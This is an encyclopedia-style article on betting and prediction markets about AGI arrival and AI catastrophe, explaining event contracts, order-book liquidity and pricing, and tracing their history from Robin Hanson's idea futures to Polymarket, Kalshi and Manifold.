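# Betting markets on artificial general intelligence and AI catastrophe

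## How a bet on an AI event works

In a betting market on artificial intelligence, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated AI event happens by a stated date. The event may be the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, or a disaster caused by AI. These markets are a type of prediction market. Traders also use prediction markets to bet on elections, wars, interest rates and sport, and outsiders read the prices as forecasts. The case for reading prices this way draws on Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that prices combine knowledge scattered among many people better than any planner can. In 2007, Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and other scholars published a statement that prediction markets could improve public and private decisions.

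An essay in Asterisk (2026), by a former technology chief of the forecasting site Metaculus, compares that hope with what the markets became. Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest, now handle billions of dollars a month, and roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading is on sport. Dozens of markets track AI, and about $25 million has been traded on which laboratory will have the top model on a given date. Markets on AGI itself are smaller still.

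All of these markets use event contracts, which pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if the event happens by a set date and nothing otherwise.

### From listing to payout

Polymarket, a cryptocurrency-based exchange, lists a contract titled "OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?" This is an announcement contract, so the payout depends only on whether OpenAI claims to have built AGI, not on whether the claim is true.

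Each market has resolution criteria, written before trading opens, that define what counts as the event and what evidence settles it. On Polymarket, these criteria specify a source (such as an official announcement or a particular website), an end date and a way to handle ambiguous cases. The criteria determine the payout, so traders who read only the market's title take a risk.

A market starts with no shares, and the exchange creates them when two traders take opposite sides. In the contract on whether OpenAI will announce before 2027 that it has achieved AGI, a YES share pays $1 if OpenAI makes the announcement and a NO share pays $1 if it does not. Suppose one trader offers 12 cents for a YES share and another offers 88 cents for a NO share. Polymarket's *Prices & Orderbook* explains that because the two offers add up to $1, the exchange matches them, locks the dollar away as collateral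 and issues one share of each kind. Trades in the OpenAI contract work this way but are small. The log at Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* shows one trader taking 15.15 YES shares at 12 cents and another taking 15.15 NO shares at 88 cents, which locked up $15.15 in total.

A YES share and a NO share together always pay $1. Traders have already deposited that dollar, so the exchange carries no risk of its own. Polymarket's *Positions & Tokens* describes a second way to make shares, in which anyone can deposit $100, receive 100 YES shares and 100 NO shares, and offer them for sale. Anyone who holds one of each can also return the pair for $1.

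A holder can sell shares before the question resolves. The buyer of those 15.15 YES shares sold them all within about an hour, at 10.6 cents each, losing about 12% of the stake.

Once the event happens or the deadline passes, a resolver declares the outcome. The resolver can be a person, a company or a voting system. Polymarket uses UMA, a cryptocurrency protocol. Someone proposes the winning side and posts a bond, typically $750. Others then have two hours to object by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the proposal stands and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. An objection opens a second round, and an objection in that round sends the matter to the holders of UMA's token, who debate it for a day or two and then vote over about 48 hours. Under Polymarket's guide, anyone can propose an outcome, but ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*,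 which reproduces the contract's terms, lists "whitelisted" proposers, which suggests that only approved accounts can propose an outcome for this contract. Once the outcome is final, each winning share pays $1 and the losing shares are worth nothing.

### What a price of 13 cents means

Suppose a YES share costs 13 cents and the event has a 13% chance of happening. Someone who bought one YES share in each of 100 such contracts would spend $13, collect $1 from about 13 of them, and roughly break even. A NO buyer would too, paying 87 cents for an 87% chance of $1.

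A trader who puts the chance at 30% values a 13-cent YES share at 30 cents. If she buys a hundred shares for $13, she expects to gain $17 on average, a return of about 130%, but by her own estimate she has a 70% chance of losing the whole $13. Her buying pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is only 5% will pay 87 cents for a NO share that he values at 95 cents, and his buying pushes the YES price down. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances. Traders read 13 cents as a probability of about 13% because, if the chance were different, one side could easily profit.

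Gwern makes the same argument in *Prediction Markets* with a coin. If a bet pays $2 on heads, then over enough tosses a bettor who buys it for less than $1 makes money, and one who pays more than $1 loses money. He adds that this is obvious only because everyone knows the odds of a fair coin. Nobody knows the odds for AGI, and the event can't be repeated.

A market price is an average of traders' opinions weighted by money, because the size of a trader's bet depends on wealth as well as belief. Gwern sizes bets with the Kelly criterion, a formula for the fraction of one's funds to bet so that they grow fastest over a long run of bets. For a share that costs *c* and has, in the trader's view, a probability *p* of paying $1, the fraction is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). With a price of 13 cents and a belief of 30%, that gives 0.17 / 0.87, or just under 20%. A trader with $1,000 would stake about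 $195, and a trader with $100,000 and the same belief would stake about $19,500.

### Thin markets and deep ones

People who cite a prediction market usually cite its volume, the total traded over a period. Open interest is the number or value of unsettled contracts that people hold. If Ann buys 100 YES shares while Ben buys the matching 100 NO shares, volume and open interest are both 100 pairs. If Ann then sells her shares to Carl, volume rises to 200 and open interest stays at 100. A contract can therefore show a large volume because a few people traded the same shares back and forth.

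How much a trader could buy right now depends on the order book, the list of all open offers to buy and to sell, and can't be read from either number. The best bid is the highest price anyone is offering to pay, the best ask (or best offer) is the lowest price at which anyone is offering to sell, and the spread is the gap between them. Polymarket displays the midpoint between the best bid and best ask as the market's price, or the price of the last trade if the spread is wider than 10 cents. Depth is the amount of money in open offers near the midpoint. Whirligig Bear's *Don't just put the chart on the screen* proposes measuring it by counting what is available within 5 cents either side of the midpoint every hour for a day and taking the average. Traders call a market with little depth thin or illiquid.

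In this hypothetical example, two order books for the same contract each have a best bid of 12 cents for a YES share and a best ask of 14 cents, so both display the midpoint, 13 cents, as the price.

| Price asked for a YES share | On offer in the thin market | On offer in the deep market |
|---|---|---|
| 14 cents | 500 shares ($70) | 50,000 shares ($7,000) |
| 16 cents | 500 shares ($80) | 50,000 shares ($8,000) |
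| 20 cents | 500 shares ($100) | 50,000 shares ($10,000) |
| 25 cents | 600 shares ($150) | 60,000 shares ($15,000) |
| 30 cents | 1,000 shares ($300) | 100,000 shares ($30,000) |

Someone now spends $500 on YES. In the deep market, the order takes about 3,570 of the 50,000 shares at 14 cents, and the displayed price does not change. In the thin market, the same order buys all the shares in the first four rows for $400 and spends the remaining $100 at 30 cents. The best ask is now 30 cents and the best bid is still 12, a spread of 18 cents, so under Polymarket's display rule the screen would switch to the price of the last trade. This single order would therefore raise the displayed probability from 13% to 30%.

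The thin book also offers little reward for research. Suppose a trader has done months of work and knows that the chance is 30%. She would buy only the shares priced below 30 cents, which are the 2,100 in the first four rows. They cost $400 and are worth $630 on average, so her research can earn her an expected profit of at most $230, compared with $23,000 in the deep market. Trading costs have a similar effect. Dubach argues in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* that the more it costs to hold a position, the less the price reflects what the trader knows.

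Real order books can be thinner than the one in the invented example. In *PSA: Predictions markets often have very low liquidity* (2026), Eye You looked at a Polymarket contract that a widely read blogger had just cited, on whether the AI company Anthropic would reach a valuation of $500 billion. Moving the price from 90% to 75% would have cost $59, or $370 after allowing for orders on the other side of the book. On a contract about whether the US defence secretary would ban Anthropic's model Claude, a $1,000 trade would have moved Polymarket's price by 20 points. Kalshi's spread on that question was so wide that its odds jumped by 20 points or more depending on whether the last trader had bought or sold.

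Readers of that post replied that moving a price cheaply matters only if the price stays there. They pointed to a test by the blogger Scott Alexander, who spent about $2 worth of play money on the site Manifold, with the company's permission, to move a contract from 4% to 95%. Forty minutes later it was back at 4%. But a price gets corrected only if someone is watching, and that contract had 78 traders, a lot for Manifold. The log of the OpenAI contract has a gap of about sixteen hours between two consecutive bursts of small trades.

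The evidence on small markets' accuracy is less bleak than one might expect from their order books. One reply quotes Polymarket's own Brier scores, which average the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so zero is perfect and a forecast of 70% for something that happens scores 0.09. Contracts with up to $10,000 of volume average 0.09, and those above $1 million average 0.02. But some questions are easier than others, and a contract priced at 5% on something that doesn't happen can score 0.0025 without traders needing any insight. Asterisk's essay makes a more careful like-for-like comparison of several thousand contracts. It finds that higher volume went with higher accuracy among contracts that ran for 90 days or more, with no significant link among shorter ones. Paul Tetlock's 2009 study of short-run contracts on the TradeSports exchange, cited in another reply, also found that liquidity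 did not bring prices closer to outcomes. Questions about AGI tend to run for years, so they are among the contracts for which thin trading seems to reduce accuracy.

### Exchanges, play money, private bets and forecasting sites

Polymarket and Kalshi are real-money exchanges, while Manifold's traders use mana, a play-money token that nobody can cash out at face value. Unlike the real-money exchanges, Manifold lets users write their own questions, so it suits unusual contracts about AI. The Information's *When Will We Reach AGI*, for example, describes Manifold's traders as evenly split on whether AGI will come before or after 2036. Gwern thought play-money markets were about as accurate as real-money ones, but ignored them because he wanted winnings he could spend.

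In a private bet, two people agree on a stake, the odds and usually a judge, without using an exchange. They can set any terms they like, including an up-front bet, in which the person who expects catastrophe receives the money now and repays more later if the world survives. But they have no order book, so neither can sell their position when the odds change. Each also depends on the other to pay, and the odds reflect only their two opinions.

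Metaculus users enter probabilities instead of trading. The site combines these into a single forecast and scores the users once the answer is known. Because the forecast is not a market price, it needs no buyers or sellers. It can exist for any question people are willing to answer, however remote, and thin order books do not affect it. But a user who thinks the crowd is badly wrong cannot make money by correcting it.

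### Arrival and disaster

A contract on AI's future is a bet on whether a certain kind of AI will arrive, or whether AI will cause a disaster, by a given date.

Each contract on the arrival of AGI has to set its own test, because the term has no agreed meaning. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that "we've achieved AGI", and Fortune's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026) pointed out this lack of agreement. In September he announced that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra; Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘AGI has arrived’* calls AGI "a vague term". Transformative AI is a separate target, meaning AI of any design that changes the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution. A machine could pass every test for AGI and leave the economy much as it was for at least some years, so a contract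 on AGI could pay while a contract on transformative AI did not.

Questions about AI disasters stem from worries about unfriendly AI, a term used from about 2000 for a powerful AI whose goals conflict with human survival or welfare. A bet on human extinction can't pay out, because nobody would be left to pay the winner. A trader who is right about AGI's arrival can collect her dollar, though she may first have to argue over the wording. After a smaller disaster, the survivors could settle the bet if they agreed that AI was the cause.

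People who have thought about why so little money trades on either question offer a range of explanations:

- Traders may stay away because they cannot tell how a resolver will apply a loose definition.
- On extinction, as *Prediction markets are somewhat overrated within EA* points out, one side could never collect, so there is very little incentive to bet on it.
- A distant date ties up the whole stake for years, and commenters under *Don't interpret prediction market prices as probabilities* doubt that anyone will take a long bet expected to return less than inflation.
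- One trader's gain is another's loss, so anyone who suspects that the other side knows more does best to keep out, as Gwern observes.
- Market makers, who stand ready both to buy and to sell, may earn too little on such contracts to bother.
- Some traders could bring about the event they bet on, a danger that a commenter under lsusr's *Prediction Markets are for Outcomes Beyond Our Control* (2022) thinks greatest for unlikely events.
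- Exchanges build their AI contracts to entertain bettors, in Asterisk's account, and those contracts offer little to anyone with a decision to make.
- Laws and the exchanges' own policies may keep some contracts from being listed, above all those that pay out on deaths.

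## The first attempts, from 1990 to 2013

In the autumn of 1988, Robin Hanson, an AI researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area who later became an economist, had the idea of betting markets on scientific and technological questions. He called them idea futures. Over the next 25 years, people ran such markets with play money, dollars and bitcoin, and a few of the markets listed claims about AI.

### Hanson's proposal

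Hanson (1990) argued in *Could Gambling Save Science* that academics win publications, grants and tenure by telling a story that other insiders like, and gain little if an unpopular claim of theirs later proves right. He wanted researchers to bet money on disputed claims and newspapers to print the odds as the current state of expert opinion. He cited a precedent from about 1651, when chemical physicians, whom the medical establishment kept from teaching in British schools, challenged their rivals to divide several hundred patients by lot, each treat half, and count the funerals, with 300 florins at stake.

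One of Hanson's examples was Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, decades before geologists took it seriously. In a market, Wegener could have offered bets at odds of 1 to 4, in effect claiming at least a 20% chance of being right. Opponents who called the theory impossible would have had to bet against him until the price fell, or leave the market's estimate at 20%. As evidence for the theory accumulated, Wegener or his children could have sold the bets at a profit. Hanson imagined geologists judging the claim after a century, so from the start he was considering much longer bets than those on horses or elections.

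In 1992 Hanson described the plan in *Idea Futures*, an article in Extropy, a journal about life extension, AI and other future technology. One of the questions he hoped to see priced was "When will A.I.s be bucking for my job?" His coupons were event contracts, which a bank would issue in matching pairs for $1 a pair, as Polymarket does today.

Parts of the design dealt with obscure questions and questions that would take a long time to settle. A coupon could pay a share of General Motors or a unit of a mutual fund instead of cash, and the bank would hold that asset while the bet ran. The winner would collect the asset along with any growth in its value, so a long bet would not cost her the return on an ordinary investment.

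Hanson also wanted sponsors to pay for an automated market maker, which he explained with a parlour game. Red chips pay $10 if a claim proves true. When a pencil lies between 5 and 6 on a scale, the market maker sells a red chip for $6 and buys one for $5. If a player buys, the pencil moves up a step and the next red chip costs $7. A player can therefore always trade, even if nobody else at the table wants to. In the computer version, the sponsor's seed money determines how far each trade moves the price.

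Verdicts could also be expensive, and Hanson proposed a lottery to pay for them. Suppose traders hold $1,000 of coupons on whether some machine is intelligent, the terms cap the judging fee at 10%, and competent judges charge $1,000. The fee would raise only $100, so the bank gambles the whole $1,000 on a one-in-ten chance of turning it into $10,000. If it loses, the coupons are worthless and nobody needs a verdict. If it wins, the judges take their $1,000 and the winning side gets the rest. Traders' average winnings are the same as if everyone had paid a 10% fee, but most traders would presumably rather sell before the judging date than face the draw, and Hanson wanted them to sell early.

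He published a long list of objections he had met, including that the markets would be too thin, that science questions take too long to resolve, that there was no reason to trust the judges, and that it was unclear what to do with a claim such as "Nuclear war will destroy 90% of the world by 2020". He considered the law the most serious obstacle, because anti-gambling statutes made his coupons void in the United States. Britain did allow such bets, but bookmakers there saw little demand for bets on science. They took them mainly for the newspaper coverage, which attracted customers who then bet on sport, and they preferred subjects anyone could understand, like UFOs and yetis. This is weak evidence about a true exchange, since bookmakers set their own odds and few knew enough science to do so. But it suggests that making the bets legal would not be enough to attract many traders.

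### The Foresight Exchange

A group of former graduate students in Calgary read the Extropy article and built a play-money version on the web, first called Idea Futures and later the Foresight Exchange. Midas Oracle's *HISTORY* dates its founding to 22 September 1994. It opened with about 30 players. *On-line users bullish about futures market of punditry* (Arar, 1995) reported that it had about 1,200 players and 150 claims by July 1995. By June 1996 it had more than 1,500 players and 200 questions, according to Hanson's web page *Idea Futures*.

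Each player received $50 of play money a week. Anyone could write a claim, but the organisers charged $50 to post one so that they wouldn't be swamped. They refused claims on sport because bettors already had plenty of other places to bet on it. Arar found claims on a cure for AIDS, the O.J. Simpson trial, time travel and the opening weekend of the film *Waterworld*. None of those she describes is about AI, though players had a mailing list for computer-related claims. The gaps between bids and offers look narrow for such a small site. For a coupon on Bill Clinton's re-election, the best bid was 36 cents and the best offer 42. For one on whether Roman Catholic priests would be allowed to marry by 2005, they were 18 and 23.

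Hanson thought the odds were "often off" but "not terribly off", and in 1996 he said they were often too optimistic. *The Real Power of Artificial Markets* (2001), a letter in the journal *Science*, gave the exchange's price for the discovery of the Higgs boson by 2005 as 77 cents, implying a 77% chance, but physicists did not find the particle until 2012. A well-calibrated market would be wrong almost a quarter of the time at that price, so this one case is only weak evidence that the odds were too optimistic.

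When traders were short of money, prices could stay below the probabilities they believed. The exchange listed claims that the dates 1 January 2007 and 1 January 2015 "will exist". *Foresight Exchange* (O'Connor, 2003) reported that in July 2003 the first traded at 95% and the second at 93%. O'Connor blamed the players' limited funds, and thought that interest-free loans would have raised the 2007 price immediately to 100%. A player who paid 95 cents would wait almost three and a half years to gain 5 cents, a return of about 1.5% a year, and the later date offered only about 0.6% a year. Players with a fixed allowance could earn more by correcting prices elsewhere.

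The prices of these two claims show why bets on catastrophe are hard to interpret. A NO share on the 2015 claim could pay only if 2015 never came, in which case nobody could collect. It still cost 7 cents, and a buyer could profit only by reselling it. If a certainty sells for 93 cents on an exchange, a price of 5% on a disaster there could reflect real fear or a shortage of play money.

Play money kept the exchange clear of gambling law, but Paul-Choudhury (1995) thought it also left the market "little more than an interesting model". The organisers hoped to turn it into a business, and in 1995 their own players gave a price of 81 cents to the claim that a real-money version would arrive. Kittlitz (1999), a founder who ran the exchange, told a mailing list in *Status of Idea Futures Project* that the commercial plans had not worked out as hoped, although companies and universities had tried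 the software. The program also lacked a market maker, one of Hanson's main devices. The *ideafutures Project Page*, where volunteers could download the code, lists a simple one among the improvements still to be made, "to increase liquidity".

### Real money at the Foresight Institute

The same software ran a small real-money market with claims about AI. The Foresight Institute, an organisation that aims to prepare society for future technologies, set up the market at the 1999 gathering of its Senior Associates, a circle of supporters, and only they could trade. They appear to have been unusually well informed. An invitation to the next gathering, which Kittlitz forwarded to a mailing list, names the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the AI researcher Doug Lenat, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the novelist Vernor Vinge among the 1999 guests, though it does not record who placed bets.

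Technical faults shut the market for some months after that first meeting. It was running again by the 2000 gathering, where Hanson, Kittlitz and Chris Hibbert helped people use the software. Foresight Institute's *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) records that participants added $1,300 and approved two new claims, which came from a Friday evening discussion of AI and uploading. An upload is a mind that engineers create in a computer by copying the structure of a particular brain. The table gives the best bid and the best offer, in cents, for a coupon paying $1.

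| Claim | After the 1999 gathering | At the 2000 gathering |
|---|---|---|
| The first intelligence in a computer will be an upload | not yet listed | 52–55 |
| An upload will happen before 2030 | not yet listed | 20–60 |
| World product doubles between 2025 and 2030 | 30–38 | 25–50 |
| Someone wins the Feynman Grand Prize by 2010 | 15–18 | 25–30 |
| Someone wins the Feynman Grand Prize by 2015 | 30–40 | 40–50 |
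| Someone wins the Feynman Grand Prize by 2020 | 60–65 | 65–75 |
| Protein synthesis yields reliable computing elements by 2015 | 81–94 | 50–60 |

Hanson wrote the claim on world product, the total output of the world economy. He reasoned that something fundamental would have changed if the economy's doubling time fell from 15 years to 5, which means annual growth rising from about 4.7% to about 15%. The claim does not mention AI, but it is an early version of a contract on transformative AI, and a judge could settle it from economic statistics without deciding whether any machine is intelligent. The claim about the first intelligence in a computer does require that decision. Nobody has uploaded a brain, so its outcome depends on whether some other program already counts as intelligent.

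Foresight Institute took the ranges as a measure of belief, with the true odds somewhere between the two numbers, and described the wider range on world product as "more conservative". But a gap of 40 cents on uploading before 2030 mostly shows that people were not trading. Someone who put the chance at 40% would not pay 60 cents for a coupon she valued at 40, or take the opposite side by paying 80 cents for something she valued at 60. The same was true of anyone whose estimate fell between 20% and 60%. Such a person could narrow the gap by posting a new offer, but she risked a better-informed trader accepting it. A buyer at 60 cents who changed his mind at once could get back only 20.

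The narrow gap on the other upload claim is not proof of confidence either. Two people with offers three cents apart could produce it, and the range doesn't show how much they were willing to trade. The sums were small in any case, as the new money averages about $186 for each of the seven claims in the table.

Trading on the Feynman Grand Prize, a nanotechnology award, was livelier. One participant thought the prize would probably be won by 2010 and almost certainly by 2015, and bought every coupon offered below 90 cents. Others noticed and quickly bid the prices back down. A small market can evidently correct itself while its traders are in the same building. The Institute planned to promote trading between gatherings, when the traders would be apart.

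Following Hanson's 1992 idea, the organisers put the stakes in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and adjusted later deposits for the change in the fund's value. If the fund grew by 7% a year, $100 staked in 2000 would become about $760 by 2030, and the winner would collect the growth as well as the stake. Traders could therefore focus on whether the odds were right without worrying about losing thirty years of returns.

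The arrangement has a less obvious flaw for bets on economic growth. Suppose a trader puts the chance of a doubling at 30%, and expects the fund to be worth twice as much if it happens as if it does not. A YES coupon then pays out in fund units when those units are worth most. If a unit is worth $1 in the ordinary case and $2 in the boom, the coupon is worth 60 cents on average and a whole unit $1.30. She should therefore pay up to 46% of a unit for the coupon, although she thinks the chance is only 30%. If traders like her set the price, anyone who reads it as a probability will overestimate how likely they think the boom is.

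It is unclear what happened to the market and its fund after 2000. Two of its claims had dates in 2030, so the stakes on them would still be tied up today unless the traders sold their positions or the organisers closed the market early.

### Long Bets

In 2002 the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, opened a registry called Long Bets. Two people with opposite views each put up the same sum, and the winner's chosen charity receives the money. Bets must run for at least two years. According to Finney (2002), *Long Bets Foundation*, the minimum stake at launch was $1,000. Long Now later lowered it to $200.

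In *A wager on the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2002) describes his bet as meant to launch the scheme. Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, had predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil took the other side. In the test, a machine tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation. Under the terms published with *By 2029 no computer* (Kapor, 2002), the $20,000 stakes go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

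Finney saw at once that an outsider could learn little from such a bet. Kurzweil would have accepted even odds whether he thought his chance of winning was 60% or 99%. Finney wished the foundation would run an idea futures market beside each bet, so that others could trade on which side would win. It never did, and the odds of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet are still those of 2002. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the question to users of the forecasting site Metaculus, and in October 2025 their combined forecast gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance. On an exchange, Kurzweil could have sold his position at around that price, but under the bet his charity has to wait for the result.

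Gwern assessed the site as a market in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* and thought the foundation should wind it down. By February 2017, after 15 years, the site had registered 29 bets, of which 20 were still running. Their stakes totaled $1,041,800, but $1 million of that was in a single bet by the investor Warren Buffett on whether a stock index would beat hedge funds. The Kurzweil–Kapor stakes made up nearly half of the other $41,800. Gwern also reviewed about 207 predictions that nobody had yet bet against. He found some 41 on which he expected to come out ahead and offered bets, but few people, if any, accepted.

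He blamed neglect, the rule of even odds and the poor return on stakes. Even odds exclude many disagreements. If one person thinks an event 60% likely and another thinks it certain, both want the same side, so they cannot bet against each other. The poor return most discourages the long bets that the site exists for. Gwern assumed that the site's cautious fund grows by 3% a year and a stock index by 7%. A dollar staked for *t* years with a probability *p* of winning then yields 2*p* × 1.03<sup>*t*</sup> for charity on average, compared with 1.07<sup>*t*</sup> from the index. To beat the index, a donor needs a 54% chance of winning a two-year bet and a 73% chance of winning a ten-year bet. Beyond about 18 years, even a certain win yields less than the index. He considered 3% optimistic, because the foundation keeps half of the fund's growth.

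The Kurzweil–Kapor bet runs for 27 years. On the same assumptions, each dollar staked on the winning side brings that side's charity $4.44, whereas the index would have turned the dollar into $6.21. Either man would have given more to charity by leaving his stake in an index fund, even if he had been sure of winning. They presumably wanted the publicity and the argument. Buffett and his opponent avoided the problem by keeping their stakes out of the foundation's fund. They bought a US Treasury bond and later moved the money into shares of Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway.

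### Intrade and the Bitcoin exchanges

Intrade, based in Dublin, was the best-known real-money exchange in the 2000s and listed contracts on elections and other public events. Trading was patchy even on large subjects. For the 2008 presidential election, Bayesian Investor paid for an automated market maker to stimulate trading in contracts on what would follow from each candidate's victory. Intrade barred American customers in November 2012 after a regulator's complaint, and closed in March 2013 about $700,000 short of what it owed its members.

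By then several sites were taking bets in bitcoin. Bets of Bitcoin used betting pools instead of an order book. Bettors paid into a YES pool or a NO pool, and the winners divided both. With 20 bitcoin in the YES pool and 80 in the NO pool, each bitcoin on YES would return five if the event happened. Bettors could not sell their bets early, which would have been a serious drawback for a many-year bet on AI.

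Pools also reward people for waiting until the outcome is almost known, so the site gave early bets extra weight. Bitcoin Magazine's *Predictious* pointed out that no weighting works well. If the bonus for betting early is small, latecomers can still profit by betting on a near-certainty a minute before the deadline. If it is large, the size of the pools no longer shows how likely bettors think the event is. Questions that stay open longer leave more time for either problem to develop.

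The Irish developer Flavien Charlon launched Predictious in 2013. It worked like an exchange, where holders could sell their shares at any time. Each share paid 10 thousandths of a bitcoin if the event happened, and the site charged 0.2 thousandths per share on every trade. That fee is about 3% of the price of a share trading at 7 thousandths, but 20% of the price of a share trading at 1 thousandth, which implies a 10% chance. A buyer at that price would need to believe the chance was 12% just to break even. The fee was therefore proportionally largest for unlikely events, and many people would have considered human-level AI within a few years unlikely.

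The site had a category for science and technology, but Bitcoin Magazine found at launch that nearly all its contracts concerned the 2016 presidential election, celebrities, films or the price of bitcoin. Users could submit their own questions for approval, and the magazine thought Bitcoin enthusiasts would welcome more on science. Fairlay, another Bitcoin site, also let its users set the odds. CoinDesk reported that a user could state a prediction, name the odds and wait for somebody to match the bet. A person who wanted to bet on AI could therefore propose the question, but still needed someone to take the other side.

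### Contracts on unfriendly AI

No contract on unfriendly AI is known from these years. Somebody may well have proposed one on SL4 (a mailing list about advanced AI), Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias or Intrade's forum, but there is no known record of terms, a price or a trade.

The nearest example is a contract that PredictionBazaar, another of the early Bitcoin venues, offered on whether Bill Gates would read at least one of two books on the dangers of AI, *Our Final Invention* and *Superintelligence*, within two years. It already existed when *Bets on an Extreme Future*, a post on betting and "Friendly AI" (the effort to build powerful AI that is safe for humanity), proposed more bets like it, on milestones in that research. These included whether the field would reach a given annual budget by a certain year, whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known advocate, would still be working on it,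 and whether the US Congress would discuss an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which machines improve themselves.

A bet like that avoids the problem with betting on extinction, because it settles quickly and the winner is alive to collect. But its price reflects how much attention the danger receives, so a trader who expected AI to kill everyone and one who found the idea absurd could have agreed about what Bill Gates would read.

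## AGI and catastrophe contracts on today's exchanges

Polymarket and Kalshi take real-money bets on whether a company will announce that it has built AGI. The known contracts on an AI catastrophe trade in play money on Manifold, and it is unclear whether any exchange has offered one for real money.

### Polymarket's OpenAI contracts

Polymarket has run two contracts on an OpenAI announcement, the first with a deadline at the end of 2025. According to Struct, which logs Polymarket's trades, the first contract had a volume of $358,000 across 5,290 transactions, or about $68 each. By the last trades, a YES share cost a tenth of a cent, and one account bought 83 for 8 cents in total. Another trader sold about 2,250 NO shares at 99.9 cents, giving up a tenth of a cent on each to get the cash before the contract settled. Sales like that add thousands of dollars to the volume but provide no information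 about AGI.

The second contract runs to the end of 2026. It opened on 28 October 2025, according to a mirror of Polymarket's page, and by 11 June 2026 Struct showed $78,000 of volume from 504 traders. That averages $345 a day. At that pace, the total would reach about $148,000 by the deadline, about 40% of the first contract's volume. Trading may have picked up in September, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the launch briefing for GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026). Four days later, the headline of Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) still presented an OpenAI announcement before 2027 as an open bet.

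There is far less trading on ordinary days than the average suggests. In the six days or so before 11 June, Struct's log shows eleven trades, covering 329 shares, all involving the same two accounts. One sold YES shares at 13 cents, and the other sold NO shares at 88 cents, which is equivalent to bidding 12 cents for YES. This kept the spread to about a cent. The spread on the leading answer in Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, a contract with four times the volume, was between 5 and 6 cents in November 2026. So the OpenAI contract was cheap to trade in small amounts, but only while those two accounts kept their offers open.

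In five of the eleven trades, one holder sold YES while another sold NO. The exchange paid both sellers out of the dollar it was holding for each pair and cancelled the shares. These trades covered 186 of the 329 shares, and none of the other six trades created a new pair, so the money staked on the contract fell by $186 that week.

The price was also oddly steady. Late in 2025, The Information reported that Polymarket and Kalshi put the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI in 2026 at 11% to 15%. In June, with more than five months of the year gone, YES still traded at 12 or 13 cents. If the chance had been 13% on 1 January, and an announcement was equally likely at any time of year, it should have fallen to about 7% by then. Traders may have come to think an announcement more likely, or nobody may have found it worthwhile to push the price down. A trader who thought the chance was 7% could buy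 NO shares for 88 cents that he valued at 93, but Struct put the contract's liquidity at $9,139, presumably the value of all its open orders, so he could not have bought many.

### Kalshi's series

Kalshi lists one set of contracts on when OpenAI will achieve AGI and another on when any company will, each covering a series of dates. Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet, lets its users trade both. On 3 April 2026, prices on Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* implied a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

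Contracts with a series of dates give more information than a single contract, because the differences between their prices show when traders expect the event. If OpenAI has an 85% chance of reaching 2027 without an announcement and an 11% chance of making one during 2027, then the chance of an announcement that year, given none before, is 11 / 85, or 13%. For 2028 and 2029 together, the same calculation gives 18 / 74, or 24%, which is also about 13% a year. These prices fit a belief that OpenAI is about equally likely to make the announcement in any year from 2027 to 2029, if it hasn't already done so.

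The series in Solflare's undated *When will any company achieve AGI?* is harder to make sense of. It gives a 64% chance before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. By the same arithmetic, if no company has announced AGI by the start of 2029, there is a 19% chance that one will that year. The equivalent chance for 2030 is 7%. There is no obvious reason why companies that had not claimed AGI by 2030 should become so much less likely to do so.

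Someone who found this implausible could buy a YES share in the 2031 contract at 73 cents and a NO share in the 2030 contract at 29 cents, spending $1.02. The YES share pays $1 if a company makes the announcement before 2031, and the NO share pays $1 if none does before 2030. At least one share will therefore pay, and both will if the first announcement comes during 2030. The buyer risks 2 cents to win 98, and if she puts the chance of a first announcement in 2030 at 10%, she expects to gain 8 cents. Trading costs could use up much of that gain, and she might have to wait until 2031 to collect it. In a busy market, though, traders would probably have already corrected the prices.

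### Manifold's AGI and catastrophe contracts

Manifold's users have written many more contracts than the real-money exchanges offer. Some are on the date of AGI, and two are on which company will develop it first. Google DeepMind was the favourite in both of those when The Information looked. In Manifold's *AI singularity props*, an AI program adds the questions, clarifies the criteria and declares the outcomes. In March 2026, traders there gave xAI and Google DeepMind each about a 10% chance of announcing AGI before 2027, and gave a 6% chance to an agreement between the United States and China to restrict AI research because of extinction risk.

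*AI Doom Markets*, a forum post, collects Manifold's contracts on disaster. One covers whether AI will wipe out all biological life before 2100, and another covers whether an AI that had wiped out humanity would resolve the relevant markets correctly. Others cover whether there will be a military operation by 2030 or 2035 to slow AI development, which a resolver could settle from the news. According to the post, many of these markets "are not liquid".

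The contract on a rogue AI killing at least a million people shows how illiquid these markets can be. In February 2026, prices on Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* implied a 78% chance of such a disaster before 2100. That figure seems to come from eight traders who had spent 338 mana in total, about a third of the 1,000 mana Manifold was giving each new user. It also looks high because the criteria exclude any incident whose risks the operators knew about and ignored, and AI companies have been hearing warnings about rogue AI for years.

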